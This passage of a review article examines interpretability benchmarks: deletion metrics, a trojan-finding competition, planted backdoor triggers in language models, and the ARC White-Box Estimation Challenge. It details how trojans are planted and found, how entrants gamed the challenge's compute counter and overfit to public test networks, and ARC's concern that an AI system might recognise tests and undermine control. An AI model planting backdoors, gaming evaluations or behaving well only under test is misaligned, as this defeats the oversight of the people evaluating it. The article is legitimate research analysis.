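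Some of this advantage came from the odd inputs. When Hase and colleagues used classifiers that had also been trained on shortened texts, the sufficiency of random search on SNLI worsened from −0.02 to 0.15. Comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets in their main comparison, by up to 0.24. They explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1. A search that keeps the highest-scoring set will find such sets even if its designer didn't intend it to.

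The choice of classifier can also raise scores without improving the explanations. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed the classifier's confidence on the full text, so an overconfident classifier can score higher. If a team trains ten versions and publishes the one with the best comprehensiveness, it may pick one that is overconfident or happens to react strongly to fragments of text. Similarly, the CPR metric in the circuit track gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model.

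Hsia and colleagues argue that benchmarks exist to encourage people to optimise a metric within the rules, so doing this is not mere gaming. In their view, a metric is suitable for a benchmark only if working hard to improve it brings real progress. The ERASER metrics fail that standard, even if every participant is honest.

### Retraining and its costs

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed the best-known remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), before ERASER was published. Researchers delete the supposedly most important features from both the training and the test data, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on incomplete inputs, a drop in accuracy should mean that the deleted features carried useful information.

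This takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion with three training runs each, or 120 runs in total. Doing the same on ImageNet would have taken more compute than was available.

ROAR also tests a different model from the one being explained. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", the original classifier may have relied only on "superb". ROAR deletes that word and retrains the classifier, which can then use "excellent" and remain just as accurate, so a correct explanation gets a poor score.

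Encoding explanations can also score well on ROAR. In the three-bit example, the explanation always removes the one bit that matters, so the retrained model does no better than chance. ROAR therefore gives a perfect score to an explanation that never reveals *c*.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the shape of the deleted region also affects ROAR scores on images. When they deleted half of each bird photograph, the retrained model reached 71% accuracy if the deleted pixels were randomly scattered, but only 28% if they formed one randomly placed rectangle. The rectangle therefore got a much better ROAR score, although neither choice used any information about the model. Blurring the importance maps of real methods, which cannot add information about the model either, improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring also improved the score in 78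 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant meant to fix other problems with ROAR. They tested only images, so the bias may look different in text.

A remedy that needs less computation is to train the original model on shortened texts from the start. Hase and colleagues added a randomly shortened copy of every training text, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened texts. This method also lets researchers test the explanation of a single decision, which ROAR cannot do. But it doesn't help with a model someone else has already trained, and it wouldn't stop a deliberate wrapper. Hase and colleagues also caution that the random starting weights may still have some influence.

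The last option is to replace the deleted words with something less strange. In tests by Hase and colleagues, the best methods were inserting a blank placeholder and having the network ignore the deleted positions. Plausible substitutes from a language model make the text read normally, but classifiers were regularly more than 10 points less accurate with them than with the best alternative. This is possibly because a substitute adds evidence of its own, for instance if "superb" becomes "dreadful".

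### Use of the metrics in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still widely use comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls them "widely adopted", and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to check whether removing some of a language model's layers makes explanations of it less faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is more careful and lists them among several faithfulness measures that are not equivalent.

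Some recent papers adjust the metrics. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) adds "soft" versions, which blank out a random part of each word's internal vector instead of deleting the word. This removes less of the text, but classifiers are not normally trained on partly erased words either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted label changes and ignores smaller changes in confidence, so an overconfident classifier gains less. The wrapper would still score well, because it switches to another label whenever it detects a text without its highlights.

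Definitions also vary. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity", and in *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) the verbal descriptions of the two metrics are the reverse of the formulas. Comparing numbers from different papers therefore requires checking the formula and the sign.

Papers still base broad claims on these scores. *CID* (2025) introduces a new method for ranking features and, after comparing comprehensiveness and sufficiency on two datasets, describes it as "the more faithful method". The scores show only that removing or keeping the features it ranked highest had the desired effect on the tested models' predictions. Repeating the comparison on models that had also trained with missing features could show whether this effect reflects what the models learned.

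## The 2024 trojan-finding competition for image classifiers

Researchers can test an interpretability method without relying on a proxy for correctness by planting a flaw in a network and checking whether the method helps people find it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of this kind, and a competition based on it ended in March 2024.

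The winning team also identified four flaws that the organisers had kept secret, so its success didn't depend entirely on knowing the answers. But all four were the same kind, and the team compared the altered network with a clean one, which wouldn't reveal a flaw that both had learned in ordinary training.

### Planting the flaws

A trojan is a hidden association that makes a network give a chosen output when a particular trigger appears in the input. Casper and colleagues planted 12 of them in a ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They altered a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more rounds on the resulting data. For example, they relabelled some photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada", and the network learned to classify many images with forks as cicadas.

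They planted four trojans of each of three kinds:

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted onto the image | Smiley emoji → bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Whole image redrawn in a certain style | Elephant skin → ice cream | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans each worked on only one class of images. A green star, for instance, made the classifier label wallets as orangutans but was supposed to have no effect on images of anything else.

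An ordinary test set can't reveal a trojan unless it contains the trigger, so finding a trojan is like searching for an unknown bug, except that the researchers can check the answer. This check addresses the proxy gap more directly than deletion or patching metrics do, because a plausible explanation that identifies the wrong trigger counts as wrong.

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 feature attribution methods, which had an easier task because they received images that already contained a patch. A good method should have highlighted the patch. Only one of them, occlusion, consistently beat an edge detector, which outlines shapes in the image without looking at the network at all. (Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes.)

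### How people scored the explanations

The main test used nine methods that don't need images containing the trigger. Most of them generate images that push the network towards a chosen class. If the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, an image built to produce the answer "cicada" may contain fork-like shapes. Seven of the methods came from earlier work, and Casper and colleagues developed the other two.

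Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own mathematical objective. For each method, a different group of 100 people viewed these images and chose the trigger from eight options. Another group saw the images from all nine methods.

The best score was 49%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* attributes the best performance to the nine methods combined. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, a score of 49% means they recognised it about 42% of the time.

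Even that may overstate how well the methods work. Casper and colleagues warn that people forced to choose an option may pick the right one because a meaningless image happens to resemble it slightly more than the others. They suspect this happened with TABOR, a method whose images looked like random noise.

The average also hides large differences between the kinds of trojan. No method worked in general for the four style trojans. If participants recognised the other eight triggers every time and guessed at random on the styles, the average would be 71%. A method could therefore far exceed the record without solving the hardest part of the benchmark.

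### The competition and its winner

The competition was part of SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and accepted entries from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024. The main task was to beat 49% with a new method, for a prize of $4,000. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants submitted ten machine-generated images or texts for each of the 12 trojans, and the code that produced them. The organisers checked the code and then surveyed 100 people. They rejected entries that they couldn't reproduce or that relied entirely on other people's code.

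Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four successful entries, which finished in this order:

1. Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Their method modifies one of the two that Casper and colleagues had developed for the benchmark.
2. Moore and colleagues generated a rough version of the trigger, had another model describe it in words, and used both to produce a more realistic image.
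3. Nicolson measured how strongly the network's answer depended on thousands of possible concepts and submitted the top-ranked words.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow generated varied images that strongly activate the network's output for a class.

Yun and colleagues beat the previous record of 49%, but the competition report shows their score only in a chart.

The margin matters because the scores are noisy. If all 1,200 answers (from 100 people on 12 trojans) are independent, a score near 49% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points. A lead of two or three points could therefore come from the choice of raters.

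Estimating how well a method would do on other trojans is even harder, because the benchmark contains only 12. Suppose 80% of people recognise each of six triggers and 18% recognise each of the other six. The average is 49%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points if we treat the trojans as a random sample. Comparing two methods on the same trojans removes some of this uncertainty if both methods tend to do worse on the same ones.

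Casper and colleagues are modest about the overall result in the competition report, writing that it "remains challenging to help humans reliably diagnose trojans" with interpretability tools. They add that several methods can now reveal patches and natural objects, but that styles are still hard to find.

The captions in *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), by Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrate the difference. The caption for the fork trojan describes a fork on a plate. The jaguar style trojan makes the network answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, and its caption describes a dog standing in the grass. Here the method apparently found what the network normally associates with "vizsla" and missed the trigger.

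### What entrants knew in advance

All 12 triggers in the main task were public, so an entrant could see that a trigger such as the fork was missing from the generated images and adjust the method until it appeared. The code requirement doesn't prevent this. The code shows that a method can produce the submitted images, but not how many settings the entrant tried or why they chose the final ones.

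Tagade and Rumbelow, for example, report replacing their usual objective because it tended to hide subtle features, such as trojans, behind the ordinary features of a class. The change was sensible, but it would have been harder to make without knowing what the images were supposed to show.

The rules also let entrants choose which ten images the raters would see. Yun and colleagues trained their generator several times and selected patches by how well they fooled the network. For natural objects, they also checked whether the generated object belonged to a class that the altered network confused with the target. Neither criterion requires knowing the trigger, so a real search could also use them.

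The winning approach had been through several rounds of selection on the same 12 trojans. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods, built two new ones on the best of them, and published the results. Yun and colleagues then improved one of the new ones. Each step may have favoured features that help with these particular triggers, even if nobody deliberately tuned the methods to them.

### The four undisclosed trojans

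The best check on this is a second task, which used four trojans as a small private test set. Entrants had to identify each trojan's trigger, a natural object that the organisers hadn't disclosed. They had one guess per trigger and could use any method, but had to submit their code and explain their reasoning. The successful entrants for each trojan shared $1,000.

The table shows the guesses. The forced answers were lawn mower for the spoon, drum for the carrot, coho salmon for the chair, and punching bag for the potted plant.

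| Entrant | Place in main task | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Moore and colleagues | 2 | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| Nicolson | 3 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 4 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | – | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

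The record holder correctly guessed all four secret trojans. Entrants had no list of options, so this is strong evidence that the method can reveal triggers its developers don't know. The result doesn't validate the whole record, since none of the secret trojans was a patch or a style. The guesses also came from people who had developed or chosen the methods, and they may be better at reading the images than the public raters in the main task.

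Four trojans are too few to rank the methods. An entrant with a 75% chance of finding each trigger would find all four about 32% of the time, so getting four right instead of three is weak evidence that a method is better.

All eight natural-object triggers, known and secret, are among the 80 categories of COCO, a popular dataset for training object detectors. An entrant who noticed that the four known ones were COCO categories could also have narrowed the search for the secret ones to the remaining categories. Nothing indicates that anyone did, and wrong guesses such as "barrel" and "boxing gloves" aren't COCO categories. Future organisers could avoid the problem by drawing secret triggers from a less predictable source.

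### Comparing with a clean network

Several of the wrong guesses are related to the forced answer. A barrel and a basket look somewhat like a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag. The network has learned many legitimate associations for each class, which can easily hide the planted one.

The two entrants who found all four triggers dealt with this by using a second network without trojans. Nicolson looked for concepts that affected the altered network more than they affected a standard ImageNet network. Yun and colleagues compared the two networks' predictions. The descriptions of the other three entries mention no such comparison, and each of them missed at least one trigger. With five entries this is only suggestive, but it makes sense that subtracting the ordinary associations would help.

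This approach is realistic if someone has tampered with a copy of a public model and the original is still available. It would not work for a flaw that arises in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues point out that any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food. A second network trained on the same photographs would have the same association, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

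### Known, unknown and unplanted flaws

Even in the secret task, the organisers told entrants that a trojan existed, which class it produced, and that its trigger was a natural object. Someone auditing a network for unknown flaws has none of this information. They would have to examine all 1,000 classes and decide which of the many odd associations were harmful.

Every class that entrants had to examine contained a trojan, so the competition didn't test whether a method could distinguish trojaned classes from clean ones. A method that produces a convincing trigger for every class, including clean ones, would lose no points. Organisers could test for this by adding some classes without trojans and asking entrants to identify them.

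Casper and colleagues warn that planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because planting tends to create a strong association. The secret task doesn't settle this, but more entrants found the weaker trojans than the stronger ones. The chair trigger worked only 17.6% of the time and the spoon trigger 24.2%, and four of the five entrants found the chair and all five found the spoon. The carrot and potted plant triggers worked more often, but only three entrants found each.

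A method can also do badly on planted flaws and still find real ones. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool, partly because the benchmark has only 12 trojans and relies on multiple-choice questions. Nguyen identified only one secret trigger using SNAFUE, the other method Casper and colleagues developed. SNAFUE searches a large collection of photographs for pieces that change the network's answer when pasted into another image, so it can miss a trigger that the collection doesn't contain. In a separate experiment on a network without trojans, SNAFUE found that pasting in a cat could change the network's answer from "envelope" to "carton", and that pasting in young children could change it from "tandem bicycle" to "tricycle".

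These unplanted flaws mostly involved similar classes. When Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 selected photographs caused the mistake on at least half of the images.

### The 2023 challenges for mechanists

In February 2023, before the competition, Casper had planted secret rules rather than trojans. He trained two small networks on labels generated by the rules and asked researchers to recover each rule and explain how the network worked. He judged the solutions himself instead of scoring them with a metric.

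Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn won both challenges. The first network sorted handwritten digits into two groups. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, they explain that the network compared each image with one picture of a "1" and its negative. It gave one label to images that closely resembled either, and the other label to everything in between. Their version of the rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

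They also tested the mechanism. They had identified 48 neurons that detected the "1", 31 that detected its negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. If this was right, replacing a neuron's value with its value on another image that the explanation treated as equivalent should not change the network's label. When they did this for all 200 neurons at once, the label stayed the same for 93–94% of images.

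In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper confirmed the answer and called it a clear win. But he regretted publishing the picture of the "1" as a hint, because it let another person find the rule just by experimenting with the network's inputs. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that an interpretability method found it, and this is also true in a competition that accepts guesses made by any means. The explanation by Heimersheim and Hobbhahn is convincing largely because they tested the neurons as well as the rule.

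The second network was trained to label pairs of numbers according to a complicated formula. In their *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* post on this network, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn report that it had mostly memorised which regions of the number grid had which label instead of learning the formula. It filled in the gaps between the examples it had seen. They explain this process but argue that nobody could feasibly recover the formula from the network.

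Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". It would have failed an automatic test for the planted formula, even though it seems to describe the network correctly. Researchers who plant an answer know what they put in the training data, but they still have to check that the network learned it. With trojans, they can insert the trigger and see whether the network's output changes.

That check doesn't show exactly which feature the network uses. For instance, a network trained on potted plants might respond mainly to the pot. Yun and colleagues guessed "flowerpot" for that trojan, and the organisers counted it as correct. Some human judgement is therefore hard to avoid even when the organisers planted the answer. Others can check that judgement more easily if the organisers publish the guesses, as they did here.

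### Planted triggers in language models

Casper and colleagues name language models as a next step for this kind of test. The trading firm Jane Street has since planted hidden triggers in three language models and challenged people to find them. The models behave normally until someone prompts them in a specific way.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports one entrant's partial results. The entrant tried prompts and studied the models' internal activations without success, then solved some of the models with other methods that require access to their internals. According to the entrant, all three models are versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't make a planted trigger impossible to find.

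One person's partial success doesn't show whether the methods that worked on image classifiers also work on language models. To test this, researchers would need to adapt the methods to both kinds of network and compare their success on triggers that the users don't know. Several of the image methods would need major changes, because they adjust pixels in small steps, while a prompt consists of separate words.

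## The 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge

The trojan competition tested methods on only 16 planted flaws, because the organisers had to design each one and train it into a network. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, and the machine learning contest platform AIcrowd set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants receive the weights of a random network and predict its average outputs. This challenge has no such limit on test cases, because its organisers can generate as many new networks as they like. They can also measure the right answers very precisely.

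Entrants therefore can't easily win by overfitting to the test networks. The weak point was the software that counts each entry's computation. Entrants found ways to do more computation than it counted, and these tricks work just as well on new networks.

Submissions for the second and last phase close on 17 October 2026. As of early October, the organizers do not appear to have published final results for either phase, so the evidence comes from the public leaderboard, the rule changes and the entrants' own reports.

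### Calculating an average instead of sampling it

The networks are multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The weights are random and untrained. The inputs are also random, drawn independently from a standard bell curve. An entrant writes a program that takes the weights and returns each neuron's average output over all such inputs. Only the last layer counts towards the score.

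The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, or running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. The average can also be worked out from the weights. For example, a first-layer neuron might have two inputs with weights of 3 and 4. Its total then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron replaces negative totals with zero, so its average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.29.

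Deeper layers have no such exact formula, because the outputs that feed them don't follow a bell curve and aren't independent of each other. The Alignment Research Center's own method, cumulant propagation, carries an approximate description of each layer forward to the next. The description includes the averages of the neurons' outputs, how those outputs vary together, and higher-order statistics such as how lopsided their distributions are. Each step adds error, so the method becomes less accurate with depth. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), adding higher-order statistics improves the estimates at first but eventually makes them diverge.

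### The scoring rule

For each network, the score is

$$s = \text{MSE} \times \max\left(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\right)$$

and lower is better. MSE is the average squared difference between the predicted and reference values in the last layer. The reference values come from running the network on a billion inputs. *C* is the computation the entry used and *B* is the budget, both in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). If an entry goes over budget on a network, the grader replaces its predictions with zeros.

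An entry with an MSE of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that uses half its budget scores 1 × 10⁻⁷. If it had used only 5% of the budget, the rule would still count that as 10%. This minimum prevents inaccurate programs from winning by using very little of the budget.

In Phase 1, each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations. Running one input through a network takes about 4.2 million operations, so the budget was enough for about 65,000 inputs. Plain sampling gets the same score whether it uses all of them or a tenth, because halving the number of inputs doubles the MSE and halves *C*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's LLM-assisted summary of other entrants' reports, cites an estimate of 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ for that score.

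An entrant has to get more accuracy out of each operation to beat plain sampling honestly. But if the counter misses half of a sampler's operations, the sampler's score halves even though the algorithm hasn't improved.

### The Alignment Research Center's case for the task

In the long run, the Alignment Research Center wants to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in an unusual situation. Running the system on a huge number of inputs may not settle this, because a highly intelligent system might recognise the tests and behave well on them. The organisation therefore wants methods that work out a system's behaviour from its weights.

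The comparison with sampling makes this aim measurable. Anyone can estimate a network's average output by running it on enough samples. A program that estimates the average more accurately with the same amount of computing, without running the network on samples, must be using something about how the weights produce the output. This is a narrower sense of understanding than most interpretability researchers have in mind, because the program doesn't have to produce an explanation that a person could follow.

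Unlike the circuit and attribution benchmarks, the task has a right answer that anyone with enough computing power can check. The metric measures estimation well, but it is still a proxy for understanding, since the rules allow any method, including sampling. The Alignment Research Center says it strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The organizers chose untrained networks because they consider trained ones, even tiny ones, too hard for now. They plan to find good methods for random networks first and then adapt them to the changes that each step of training makes. In an earlier paper, their methods beat sampling on wide random networks but broke down as the networks got deeper.

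The organisers also offer separate prizes of $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic contribution. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that the center will award these at its own discretion and is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and LLM-written code that nobody can decipher. Separate prizes are sensible because a low error on the leaderboard could come from either a new idea or careful engineering.

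### Fresh networks for the final ranking

The grader ran every Phase 1 submission on 50 public networks, which were used for the public leaderboard, and 50 private networks that let the organisers check for overfitting. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely to be chance. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) says, without naming anyone, that some submissions were clearly overfitting to the public networks, "including their IDs and names". For example, a program can recognise a network by its name and return a stored answer.

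The rules allowed this, but it shouldn't help anyone win a prize, because the organisers rerun the final submissions on new networks, generated from random seeds they haven't used before. Each team could choose up to two submissions for this final evaluation. If a team chose none, the organisers took its two best on the public leaderboard.

A fixed private set would offer less protection than fresh networks. Phase 1 lasted 54 days and allowed 50 submissions a day, so a team could have made up to 2,700. If the organisers had reported private scores each time, entrants could have adapted to them, as they can with any reused test set. Even without reported scores, the private networks could leak, or a submission could identify them. Entrants cannot adapt to fresh networks before they commit to their final choices.

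Generating networks also lets the organisers choose the size of the test. They plan to use enough networks to separate closely matched entries, and AIcrowd says it will generate more to resolve near-ties. A larger test reduces the role of luck in deciding the winner, which keeping a 50-item test set secret would not do. The benchmarks in earlier sections were harder to enlarge because someone had to collect or write every new item.

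Fresh networks should also make a drop in score easier to interpret. A new set drawn from the same random process should differ in difficulty from the old set only by chance, whereas the new ImageNet photographs were slightly harder than the old ones.

In Phase 1, however, chance could have a large effect on scores. *"Unusually easy leaderboard set" effect is gone*, a forum post that seems to consist mostly of an AI assistant's analysis, examined how one method's errors varied across networks. The hardest 10% of networks accounted for 40% of its total error, so an average over 50 networks depended heavily on about five of them. The leaderboard's 50 networks were also easier than all but about 0.2% of random draws from the published networks.

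The post gives an example score of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ on the leaderboard and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the published networks. If the final networks are typical, Phase 1 scores could get worse by about a third without any overfitting. The fairest check for overfitting is therefore whether an entry's score worsens more than the scores of similar entries. The post found that difficulty varied much less among the shallower networks in Phase 2, and that the leaderboard networks in that phase were typical.

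### Loopholes in the cost counter

Entrants do their calculations with flopscope, a library that counts each operation. In Phase 1 they could also run other code. The grader timed this code and counted each second as 10¹¹ operations, or 37% of the budget.

The table shows the main gaps that entrants exploited, and what the organisers changed before Phase 1 ended.

| Gap in the accounting | How entrants used it | Change |
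|---|---|---|
| Wide and complex numbers cost the same as ordinary ones | Packed two values into one number | Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers costs double, and a complex multiplication counts as at least six operations |
| Moving data was free | Calculated a large table in advance and looked up the results | Copying costs one operation per element written, and looking up costs four |
| The time charge assumed one processor core, but outside code could use several | Ran their own compiled code on many cores at once | Outside code gets one core |

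Complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, illustrate the first trick. Suppose a sampler has to multiply two values, *a* and *b*, by the same weight *w*. It can pack them into a single complex number, *a* + *bi*, and multiply that by *w* to get *wa* + *wbi*. This gives both products, but the counter recorded only one multiplication. In the thread under AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!*, one entrant said that their two latest submissions were "just flops accounting tricks" and that their true score should be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Other entrants complained that they could no longer tell which leading scores were real.

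The third gap was larger. In a reply to the Phase 1 update, a participant estimated that one modern core performs 1.5 to 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second on this kind of work. The grader had given outside code the equivalent of eight cores, so the code could perform roughly 12 to 16 times as many operations in a second as the 10¹¹ that the second counted as. A sampler that used all of them could cut its score by the same factor. The participant observed that the restriction to one core worsened the top scores about sixfold.

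Even on one core, work done outside the official library was still charged as little as half as much as the same work done inside it. After the change, the library counted only 2 to 13 million operations for some leading entries, out of a total charge of 230 to 270 billion, so almost all of their work was happening outside it. *Recommendation*, a post by another entrant, reported the same pattern and added that identical submissions got quite different scores at different times, because the time charge depended on how busy the grading machines were.

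Most entrants weren't doing this. In a random sample of submissions, the organisers found that the vast majority did their work through the official library. But a large discount is most likely among the top few entries.

Calling all of this cheating would be unfair, because the Phase 1 rules let entrants bring their own compiled code. The organisers also said that they would not disqualify an entrant just for finding a gap in how the counter measured computation, but would close the gap and rerun the affected entries. Tampering with the counter, for instance by changing its totals in memory, was always forbidden. But a low score was weak evidence of a better estimation method when the counter missed or undercounted most of the computation.

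Testing on fresh networks doesn't solve this problem, because packing two values into one number reduces the measured compute equally on every network. The organisers can remove the advantage only by correcting how they measure compute or checking how an entry works.

### Open code for finding and using errors

The organisers published the code of the counter and the grader, and offered $500 to $5,000 for useful community contributions. Participants found several errors this way. One showed that the counter counted too little for solving batches of equations. Another found that it gave certain empty calculations a negative count, and wrote the fix. Several of these corrections went into the official software before Phase 1 ended.

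The same openness made exploitation easier, because entrants could look up which operations were free and design their programs around them. Detailed public records of each submission's computing use also helped participants spot suspicious entries, including the one that behaved differently on public and private networks.

A participant showed that packing many true/false values into one integer reduces the compute counted for logical operations by a factor of up to 32. The organisers confirmed the trick but left the counting rule unchanged, because the counter can't distinguish a packed integer from an ordinary one. They permit the trick as part of an estimation method. If a team uses it mainly to run more samples, the Alignment Research Center may adjust the entry's score or disqualify it, so the final ranking will depend partly on human judgement.

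Participants have continued to report errors in the counter during Phase 2. AIcrowd said in marius_binner's thread that it would release a corrected version, rescore the affected entries, and only then let teams choose their final submissions.

### What changed in Phase 2

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced a ban on outside computation, which replaced the earlier charge for it. Entrants must now do all their calculations through flopscope. Ordinary Python code may only decide which operations to call next, and it gets at most 0.4 seconds per network. The rules forbid compiled code, parallel threads and any other computation that flopscope doesn't count. *Recommendation* had proposed much the same rule as one of three options, arguing that it would make scores independent of the hardware.

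The ban still needs enforcement, since 0.4 seconds is enough time for a useful amount of hidden arithmetic. Automated checks run on every submission, and a person reviews the cases they can't resolve. An entry can appear on the leaderboard before its review is finished, so a high rank doesn't show that it followed the rules.

The organisers also cut the limit from 50 submissions a day to 10. They gave no reason, but the change reduces the opportunity to tune entries to the leaderboard. The new limit still allows about 610 submissions over the whole phase, compared with about 22 in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's competition. The fresh networks matter much more for the final ranking than the lower limit does.

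The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, so the organisers also made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This is reasonable for a contest meant to encourage research on such methods. But if cumulant propagation wins Phase 2, it will have won on networks chosen partly to suit it, and a claim that it beats sampling in general would also need evidence from the deeper networks of Phase 1.

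### The leading methods in Phase 1

AIcrowd said at the start of Phase 2 that the final evaluation of Phase 1 was still in progress. Without the final results, nobody can tell how much the scores and ranking differ from the public ones. One participant gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The organisers plan a report with the final leaderboard and an overview of the methods.

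The best available account is jamesrahenry's. Most of the figures are the entrants' own, and others may not have reproduced them. The table lists public scores in units of 10⁻⁷ and two calculated reference points.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling (estimate) | 6.2 |
| Team Puffi, evenly spread samples with an analytical correction | 0.91 |
| Kellen Heraty, evenly spread samples with pruning | 0.97 |
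| Team Puffi, calculation without sampling | 16.5 |
| Hypothetical method that knows each layer's exact averages and covariances | 0.55 |

The two leading entries in the table chose inputs that covered the space of directions more evenly than random inputs would, and they saved computation by skipping neurons that had little or no effect. Team Puffi then corrected the sampled answer with an analytical calculation of the first nine layers. This correction reduced the error by 17.6%, a factor of about 1.2, and helped on 34 of the 50 networks. The entry as a whole beat plain sampling by a factor of about 7, so most of its advantage came from better sampling and less computation.

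Team Puffi's entry without sampling was much worse than plain sampling, even though it made progress on the Alignment Research Center's approach. Its error was 77% lower than that of a version of cumulant propagation that tracks statistics up to the third order, measured on the same networks.

The last row shows a hypothetical method from another entrant, who replaced parts of an estimator with their true values to see how much a perfect version could improve the score. Even exact averages and covariances at every layer would give a score only about 1.7 times better than Team Puffi's best. To do much better on networks this deep, a method without sampling would have to track more than these two statistics.

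Two entries had far lower public scores, about 400 and 6,500 times better than plain sampling. jamesrahenry reports that both disappeared from the leaderboard after a final rescoring, and that no published technique could explain their accuracy. The organisers may have found rule violations, but this is a guess, as there is no public explanation. Almost all other scores stayed the same after the rescoring.

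### What a winning entry would show about trained networks

A clear win on the fresh networks, with sound accounting, would be good evidence that a method estimates averages efficiently for random networks of that shape. It would be little evidence of how the method performs on trained networks, even ones of the same size. Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, but many leading methods rely on mathematical properties of random weights or on constants fitted to thousands of random examples. The analytical part of Team Puffi's entry, for instance, has 90 fitted coefficients.

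Accurate averages are also far from sufficient for detecting rare behaviour, which is the Alignment Research Center's eventual aim. Team Puffi's best entry has a typical error of about 0.0004 per neuron. Suppose a hidden behaviour raised one neuron's output by 10 on one input in a million. The neuron's average would rise by only 0.00001, far too little to detect with an error of that size. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't reveal the behaviour unless someone knew what the average would have been without it.

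The Alignment Research Center presents random networks as a first step and doesn't claim that a winning method would already work on trained ones. Researchers could test its plan by saving copies of a small network throughout training and comparing the winning method with sampling on each copy. If the method keeps its advantage with only small adjustments, the plan will look much more promising. If it loses the advantage after a few training steps, the challenge will have produced a better algorithm for random networks, but no clear way to extend it to the systems the organisation wants to understand.

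## Missing controls: untrained networks, simple baselines and error bars

In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, anyone can see how much an entry improves on plain sampling. Many interpretability scores have no such reference point. An accuracy of 80% would look much less impressive if the same method got 78% on an untrained network, or if a far simpler method got 90%.

A control is a run in which a sound method should find nothing, such as a test on an untrained network, which Sutter and colleagues used for featurizers. If a method scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence of what the trained network learned. The method may still have found something real, such as a pattern in the input text, because random layers pass on a lot of information about their input.

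Since 2018, researchers have run controls on several popular methods. The results usually count more clearly against the metric than against the method.

### Saliency maps on randomised networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) provided the first well-known case. A saliency map is a feature attribution that marks how important each pixel of an image is. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that helps someone debug the network has to change when the weights change. For example, if a network computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, its gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so an explanation that reports the gradient changes with the weights.

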